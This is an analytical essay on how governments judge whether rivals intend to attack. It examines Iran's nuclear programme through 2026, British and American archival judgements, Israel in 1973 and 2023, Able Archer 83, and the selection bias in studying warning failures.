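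Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. It agreed on inspection procedures in September but cancelled the agreement in November, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In early 2026 the United States sent its largest force to the Middle East since 2003 while negotiating with Iran through mediators. Iran's leaders had to judge whether the United States was applying pressure or preparing to attack, as Ukraine's leaders had to judge Russia's buildup four years earlier. The last talks took place on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Khamenei.

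The American government gave several reasons for the new war. Officials said they had to set back a nuclear weapons programme or pre-empt an Iranian missile attack (Fortune, 2026). The first reason is preventive and needs evidence about Iran's long-term aims, while the second needs evidence that Iran was about to launch.

American intelligence gave the nuclear argument little support. In written testimony to the Senate in March, Gabbard said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort since to rebuild its enrichment capability, according to Asianet Newsable. In her opening statement to the House committee on 19 March, however, she said that before the war Iran had been "trying to recover" from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure and still intended to rebuild enrichment. The statements leave quite different impressions, but they are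 compatible if Iran was clearing rubble and protecting equipment without yet installing new centrifuges.

Senators also asked about the White House's claim that Iran posed an "imminent" nuclear threat. Gabbard answered that only the president could make that judgement, Zeale reported. Whether a threat is imminent is largely a question of fact, the kind intelligence agencies exist to answer, though the president must decide whether the threat justifies war.

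### What is known by December 2026

The fighting has stopped and restarted several times since, and inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it did not know where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In the last quarter, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, which was undamaged (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The 440.9 kilograms are therefore an estimate of what Iran had in June 2025. In February, the IAEA and Western governments believed that much of it was intact (The Express Tribune, 2026).

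Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador said blaming Iran for the lack of inspections reversed cause and effect. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling".

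Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence that it is building a bomb. A government building one would keep inspectors out, but so might a government that feared its enemies would bomb any uranium the inspectors located. Iran still has a legal duty to admit them, and the IAEA says the duty does not lapse because of the attacks.

Much of the concern is about Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there in autumn 2025. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time. Grossi said in November that Iran had no nuclear weapon and that Pickaxe Mountain had contained no nuclear equipment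 when inspectors last visited, according to *گروسی* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Iran. Iran could have moved equipment there since that visit.

In July 2026 American officials told the New York Times that Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, was keener on a nuclear weapon than his father. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported this as active pursuit. But the same officials had seen no move to restart enrichment or weapons work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. The officials said he wanted a thermonuclear warhead for a long-range missile. This is much harder to build than the crude bomb Iranian engineers had been considering, so their account is evidence of a distant ambition.

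| Date | Who | On capability | On a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | US intelligence | A stockpile without precedent for a state without nuclear weapons | No weapon under construction and no authorisation |
| June 2025 | Israeli intelligence | A bomb fast approaching | Iran had decided to speed up enrichment and weapons work |
| March 2026 | US intelligence | Enrichment programme "obliterated" | Iran still intended to rebuild enrichment |
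| July 2026 | US officials | No restart of enrichment, but centrifuges moved to Pickaxe Mountain | A new leader who is more interested in a weapon |
| November 2026 | IAEA | Size and location of the uranium stock unknown | No finding |

### The argument over acting early

Supporters of early action argue that a nuclear programme is easiest to stop before it produces a bomb, because any attack after that risks nuclear retaliation. A state that waits for proof of a decision may also act too late, since the last step in enrichment takes days and Iran could do it in a plant that nobody has found. The unlocated plant at Isfahan makes this worry reasonable. Supporters can also point to Syria, which never rebuilt the secret reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

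Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it could operate, is a less encouraging precedent. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq had been drifting towards a bomb without a firm decision, and that the attack led Saddam to start a secret and much more determined programme. Inspectors uncovered that programme after 1991. Leaving a programme alone does not always lead to disaster. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, and China has never used a nuclear weapon.

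The chance that Iran gets a bomb is the chance that its leaders decide to build one multiplied by the chance that they then succeed. Bombing lowers the chance of success but may raise the chance of a decision to build. Suppose that before an attack the chance of success is 90 per cent and the chance of a decision is 10 per cent, so the overall chance is 9 per cent. If bombing cuts the chance of success to 20 per cent but raises the chance of a decision to 40 per cent, the overall chance is 8 per cent, barely lower than before. If repairs later raise the chance of success to 50 per cent while the chance of a decision stays at 40 per cent, the overall chance is 20 per cent.

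American agencies believe that killing Khamenei strengthened Iran's nuclear ambitions. According to The Jerusalem Post, officials who had argued that only a bomb could deter American and Israeli attacks may now have more influence. But much of the intelligence about the views of the new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, dates from before the war, when he was not in charge. It is stronger evidence that the attackers replaced a cautious leader with one keener on a bomb than that the bombing changed anyone's mind. Mojtaba has also been in hiding, so the agencies have had little chance to learn what he thinks now.

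The strikes clearly reduced what Iran could do in the short run, though perhaps not by much. American assessments reported in July suggested that the strikes might have set Iran back by only six months if it had begun repairs immediately. Iran apparently did not, possibly in part because it feared another attack.

The attacks also made it harder to detect a decision to build a bomb. Before June 2025 the IAEA had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, and its inspectors were at Fordow three days before the bombing. They would probably have noticed quickly, and in time to respond, if Iran had diverted uranium from these sites or begun enriching it to 90 per cent there, which strengthened the case for waiting. On the public evidence, waiting was better justified than attacking in June 2025, unless Israel had proof of a decision. The case for waiting is weaker now because inspectors can no longer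 verify the uranium and Iran may have more reason to turn it into a bomb.

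## How governments judge intentions in practice, and their errors

Waiting for evidence that a rival has decided to attack is safe only if officials recognise that evidence when it arrives. Historians can check how well officials do this, because governments eventually release records of ministers and intelligence officers arguing about a rival's aims. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials, to find out what evidence these decision-makers and analysts had relied on.

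### Leaders look at people, agencies count weapons

Yarhi-Milo studied British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American judgements of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She asked whether officials thought the rival was bent on expansion, waiting for opportunities or content with things as they were. In each case she tested three theses by checking when officials changed their minds and what reasons they gave.

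| Thesis | What should change an observer's mind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Growth or cuts in the rival's forces | Fits intelligence agencies, but not leaders |
| Behaviour | Costly actions other than arming, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty | Fits leaders moderately well, but not agencies |
| Selective attention | For leaders, whatever fits their beliefs or makes a vivid impression; for agencies, whatever they know most about, usually weapons | Fits best in all three cases |

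After meeting Hitler in September 1938 to discuss the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Britain's military chiefs instead relied on their estimates of German strength. In April 1938 they calculated that the German army would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they generally thought Germany unlikely to fight before it was ready. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. The chiefs had treated Germany's lack of readiness as evidence against an attack, but Hitler was willing to fight with less than they thought he needed.

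In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent President Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet weapons, although the rapid growth of the Soviet arsenal alarmed American officials. The intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet aims, but they all based their judgements on military strength, and those that thought Soviet forces were stronger also expected more aggression.

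Carter said the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else had. He also felt that Leonid Brezhnev had betrayed the understanding they reached in Vienna six months earlier. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw the invasion as a mainly defensive move that broke with past Soviet behaviour.

Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and came to call him a friend. By mid-1988 he and his secretary of state, George Shultz, believed that Soviet aims had changed, partly because Soviet troops were leaving Afghanistan and Gorbachev had proposed competitive elections. The intelligence agencies, still impressed by Soviet weapons programmes, thought Gorbachev was only changing tactics and did not revise their view until mid-1989. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, never changed his mind about Soviet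 aims.

Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in the agencies' estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project how many weapons Moscow would build, then used those projections as evidence of its intentions. Team B's reading of Soviet weapons had been similarly circular.

By design, the study does not assess who was right. Later events suggest that Chamberlain's impression of Hitler was disastrously wrong and Reagan's of Gorbachev largely right. Soviet records opened since the Cold War suggest that the Politburo invaded Afghanistan mainly because it feared losing a friendly government on its border, which would mean Vance understood the invasion better than Carter did. Since a liar and a sincere reformer can both charm a visitor, a good impression is weak evidence of a leader's intentions. Reagan could at least check his impression against Gorbachev's actions.

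All three cases also involve democracies judging non-democracies, because other governments have not opened enough of their archives. The findings may not apply to how Xi Jinping's advisers read American intentions. The British case is a weak test of how intelligence agencies reason, because the Foreign Office, not the military chiefs, was responsible for judging German politics. "Vividness" is hard to separate from cost. The invasion of Afghanistan was shocking and also expensive for the Soviet Union, so Carter's reaction fits both the behaviour thesis and selective attention.

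The difference between leaders and agencies is still convincing because it appears in all three cases. It is a reason to be cautious about Trump's report that Xi promised not to invade Taiwan, since Trump probably gives that conversation more weight than an analyst counting landing barges would.

### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israeli intelligence had seen both armies mass but misjudged what Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, needed before he would go to war.

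The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, blamed the failure to foresee the 1973 attack on a set of beliefs known as "the conception". Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, especially at its airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The belief about Egypt was based on good sources, but in 1972 Sadat settled on a smaller war that did not require long-range bombers. He planned for his army to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, which would force the great powers to negotiate.

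Israel's leaders had political reasons to expect peace as well. INSS's *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War* describes a speech that July in which Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, stressed that neither superpower wanted a war. Israeli officials generally thought that Egypt depended too heavily on Moscow to ignore Soviet wishes.

They had also experienced two earlier alarms. In November 1972 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, put the chance of an attempt to cross the canal at "close to zero", according to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. Sadat dropped the plan for the time being.

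In April 1973 new reports pointed to an attack in mid-May. Zeira again thought it very unlikely. Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared for war anyway. Their alert, called Blue-White, lasted into August and by common estimates cost at least $10 million. No attack came, which made Zeira seem right and the alert a waste of money.

The usual Israeli account is that Egypt and Syria were about to attack that spring and that Israel's preparations deterred them. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes this, using Egyptian memoirs and the minutes of Israeli meetings. It argues that Israeli leaders did not expect immediate war, and that the army called up reservists for an Independence Day parade. The leaders were worried because Libyan Mirages and Iraqi Hunters had arrived in Egypt, giving it aircraft that could strike inside Israel. The lack of such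 aircraft was supposed to hold Egypt back. The government told the army to prepare for war by the end of the summer, but in October its leaders did not act on that directive.

By then Israel had plenty of warnings. According to Brookings, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel on 25 September. He told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Egypt and Syria were preparing to attack. On the night of 4 October, Israel learned that Soviet advisers' families were leaving Syria. But military intelligence explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise. Ynet reported that Elazar later testified that Egypt had held such exercises before and that intelligence officers knew what one looked like.

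Frequent exercises make a massed army weaker evidence of an attack, as in the earlier mobilisation example. But the Agranat Commission found that the October deployment was unprecedented in its size and in how it faced the front lines. The analysts should have asked how often Egypt and Syria deployed on that scale and in that formation in peacetime.

Israel had planted listening devices inside Egypt to pick up preparations for an attack, and Zeira saw them as insurance in case his analysts were wrong. By most accounts, which Zeira disputed, he refused to switch them on until a few days before the war, and then only for a few hours. Ministers who believed the devices were working were reassured when no warning came from them, although the devices could not have detected an attack while they were off.

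On 5 October, five of the six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria in Zeira's research department thought war was certain or highly likely. The department's paper that day listed many signs of preparation but still rated the probability of war as low, and the leaders who read it never learned that most of the specialists disagreed. That night a Mossad source, Ashraf Marwan, warned that both armies would attack the next day. The Mossad chief's telegram changed the estimate from "low probability" to near certainty, according to the Israel State Archives. At about 4.30 a.m., Zeira told the army to expect war at 6 p.m., but it began at about 2 p.m.

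A low probability of attack was also a poor reason not to mobilise, given how much Israel could lose. The war killed more than 2,600 of its soldiers. If calling up reservists costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, the earlier rule for acting early makes mobilising worthwhile above a 2 per cent chance of attack. An analyst might call both 1 per cent and 10 per cent "low", but only 10 per cent would justify mobilising in this example. Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the front, but he did not call up the reserves. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) treats the alert and reinforcements as sensible risk management. The commission thought he should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week, even though Egypt's intentions were unclear.

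American analysts made the same mistake, partly because they trusted Israel to judge the threat it faced, so their agreement with Israel was only partly independent. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) describes a report of 29 September that detailed a Syrian plan to attack along an 80-kilometre front. On 4 October the agencies still called major hostilities unlikely. Some Americans had judged the risk better in May. An official estimate that month said that Egypt, if it attacked, would do so in spite of the military consequences. Roger Merrick, a junior State Department analyst, also thought that month that war within six months was more likely than not unless the United States launched a credible peace initiative, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*.

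The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the conception as the kind of working assumption every analyst needs. That defence is fair for 1971 but weaker for October 1973, after the aircraft had arrived and most of Zeira's own specialists had changed their minds.

### Able Archer 83

Ten years after Israel explained away real preparations for war, Soviet intelligence made nearly the opposite mistake by searching for preparations that did not exist.

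From 1981, under a programme called RYaN, the KGB and Soviet military intelligence told officers abroad to look for signs that the West was about to launch a nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described the instructions. Officers were to count lit windows in government buildings at night and watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid. He said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them.

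The list looks sensible, since an army preparing for war does need blood, but some of the signs also have ordinary causes. Officials work late during budget disputes and elections, for example. Without a record of how often the signs appeared in ordinary weeks, nobody in Moscow could work out what they meant. The officers also had little reason to report that things looked normal.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed nuclear launch procedures. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. The Soviets had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Some writers have called the exercise too routine to frighten anyone. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, replied that it had several new features, including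 a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe.

Historians still disagree about how alarmed Moscow was. The main evidence for serious alarm is a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. It concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" (National Security Archive, 2015). The panel thought that Soviet military leaders might have feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and that some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt one or strike back. Soviet forces raised their readiness and the Soviet Union suspended air traffic, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*.

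A CIA review in 1984 had played down the danger. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argued that Soviet and allied intelligence services followed the exercise closely and understood what it was.

Soviet documents do not establish how much Soviet leaders feared an attack during Able Archer. The National Security Archive (2018) concluded from them that senior people in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees", which could mean anything from mild worry to panic. One of the documents is a speech about the risk of war that Yuri Andropov gave as head of the KGB. He left that job in 1982, the year before Able Archer, so the speech helps explain why the KGB was looking for signs of an attack but cannot show what anyone believed during the exercise.

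The military alert is also ambiguous. A government that feared an attack would raise its readiness, but so would one that knew about the exercise and was only being cautious. The Soviet Union had reason for caution, since it had itself used an exercise to hide preparations for invading Czechoslovakia. A government that expected nuclear war within days would probably also have called up reservists and moved its leaders to shelters, and there is no good evidence that the Soviet Union did either. Some Soviet officers were probably frightened, but the evidence that their leaders were close to ordering an attack is weak.

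The danger also depended on how the Americans responded. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for American air forces in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level in response. If the Americans had raised it, Soviet officers would have had a real sign of war preparation to report. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan later wondered in writing whether the Soviets were "scared of us" and said he wanted to explore this with them face to face, while his intelligence agencies remained divided.

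### The Hamas attack plan

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza, broke through the border fence into Israel. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an assault more than a year before the attack. Israel called the document, which was about 40 pages long, "Jericho Wall".

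Hamas's attack plan described a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and remote-controlled machine guns along the fence, and gunmen crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. It gave no date. Israeli officers who read it judged the attack too difficult for Hamas.

War Plan Red showed that a plan does not prove a decision to use it, but Hamas was training to carry this one out. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a day-long Hamas exercise closely matched the document. A colonel in the division that guarded the Gaza border praised her work but called the scenario imaginary. Hamas had moved from a contingency plan to a rehearsed option on the ladder from ability to order. The rehearsal was also evidence that Hamas might be able to do what the officers thought it could not.

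The officers were judging net capability. Hamas probably could not have sent large forces into Israel while the fence's sensors and guns were working and troops were nearby to respond. But Hamas's plan began by disabling those defences, so an analyst who assumed they would work was also assuming that the plan would fail. To check that assumption, analysts would have had to study weaknesses in Israel's own army as well as Hamas, and intelligence analysts seldom study their own side.

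This was harder to correct because Israel's leaders and commanders also thought that Hamas was deterred and preferred to keep governing Gaza, with the help of money from Qatar and permits for Gazans to work in Israel. Because they thought Hamas did not want a war, its exercise looked like a show for its supporters. They had little reason to reconsider its intentions while they believed it could not carry out the plan.

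The Israeli army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that planners had expected a ground raid through at most eight points on the border, while Hamas used about 60 routes. In the hours before the attack, Israeli officers noticed that dozens of Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza. They discussed this and other signs but decided that an exercise was a likely explanation, as Zeira's department had in 1973.

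### Why the record misleads

These failures are famous because wars or near-disasters made people investigate them. At least four books on the 1973 war came out in 1974, according to the CIA history. Governments also judge correctly all the time that another state will not attack, but those judgements leave no event to study. Hardly anyone outside Israel has heard of the alarm of December 1972, when Zeira correctly doubted that Egypt would cross the canal.

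A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose an agency assesses 200 tense situations.

| | Rival attacked | Rival did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agency warned | 6 | 19 |
| Agency did not warn | 4 | 171 |

The agency was right in 177 of 200 cases, but someone who reads only about the four surprises would think it useless. Counting correct answers is also misleading, because an agency that never issued a warning would be right 190 times and miss all ten attacks.

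Some of the 19 false alarms may also have prevented an attack, as Biden's call to Putin may have done in April 2021. If five of them did, the agency detected 11 of 15 planned attacks instead of 6 of 10, and 44 per cent of its warnings were right instead of 24 per cent. Outsiders usually cannot identify such cases without the rival's secret records.

Even good records may not establish what a state intended, as the dispute over spring 1973 shows. Egypt may have called off a planned attack because of Israel's preparations or because of the diplomacy that the CIA history credits, or it may never have planned to attack in May. If Israel's preparations prevented a war, their success misled Israel's leaders into trusting Zeira's reassurances in October.

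When Marwan gave his warning in London, he put the chance of war at 99 per cent, allowing 1 per cent for Sadat changing his mind. He suggested that Israel publish what it knew, and the Mossad chief passed on the idea as a way to stop the attack, according to Ynet (2018). If Israel had done so and Sadat had called off the war, many Israelis would have remembered October 1973 as the third false alarm in a year. The American warnings about Ukraine would also have looked like false alarms if publishing them had persuaded Putin not to invade.

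The same problem affects the claim in Gat's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024) that twentieth-century attackers achieved surprise every time they attempted it. That record is a good reason not to rely on warning alone. But it leaves out attacks that leaders abandoned because the other side had noticed, so the true success rate is probably lower.

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to calling a whole warning effort a success or a failure. She rates it on three scales: whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether those people were willing to listen and act. These scales show where the warning efforts of 1973, 1983 and 2023 each failed.

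| | Analysis | Communication | Leaders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | Wrong at the top, though most of the senior specialists were right by 5 October | Poor, because leaders did not hear the specialists' view | Late, but quick once Marwan's warning arrived |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Poor, because the signs were common in peacetime | Fast, but officers passed on reports they did not believe | Disputed: some forces went on alert |
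| Israel, 2023 | Mixed: the plan was in hand and one analyst saw its importance | Poor, because a senior officer dismissed her warning | Hard to judge, because it is unclear whether top politicians saw the plan |

Identifying each fault separately is more useful than giving a single verdict, because each needs a different remedy. Israel in 1973 needed a way for dissenting analysts to reach ministers, while faster reporting would have made the Soviet programme worse.

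Ikani also criticizes researchers for concentrating on isolated failures, but her own examples only partly solve this problem. She uses British warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and European Union warnings before Russia seized Crimea in 2014. She shows that performance varied across the three scales, but the feared event happened in every case. Her typology would be a better guide to warning in general if researchers also applied it to crises in which the feared event did not happen.

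Studying only missed attacks can push analysts into the opposite error of seeing threats that don't exist. The memory of underestimating Iraq before 1991 probably had this effect in 2003, when analysts wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. After the Yom Kippur War, Israel's military intelligence set up a department to argue against its prevailing views. When Sadat flew to Jerusalem in November 1977 to seek peace, military intelligence still thought the visit might be part of a deception.
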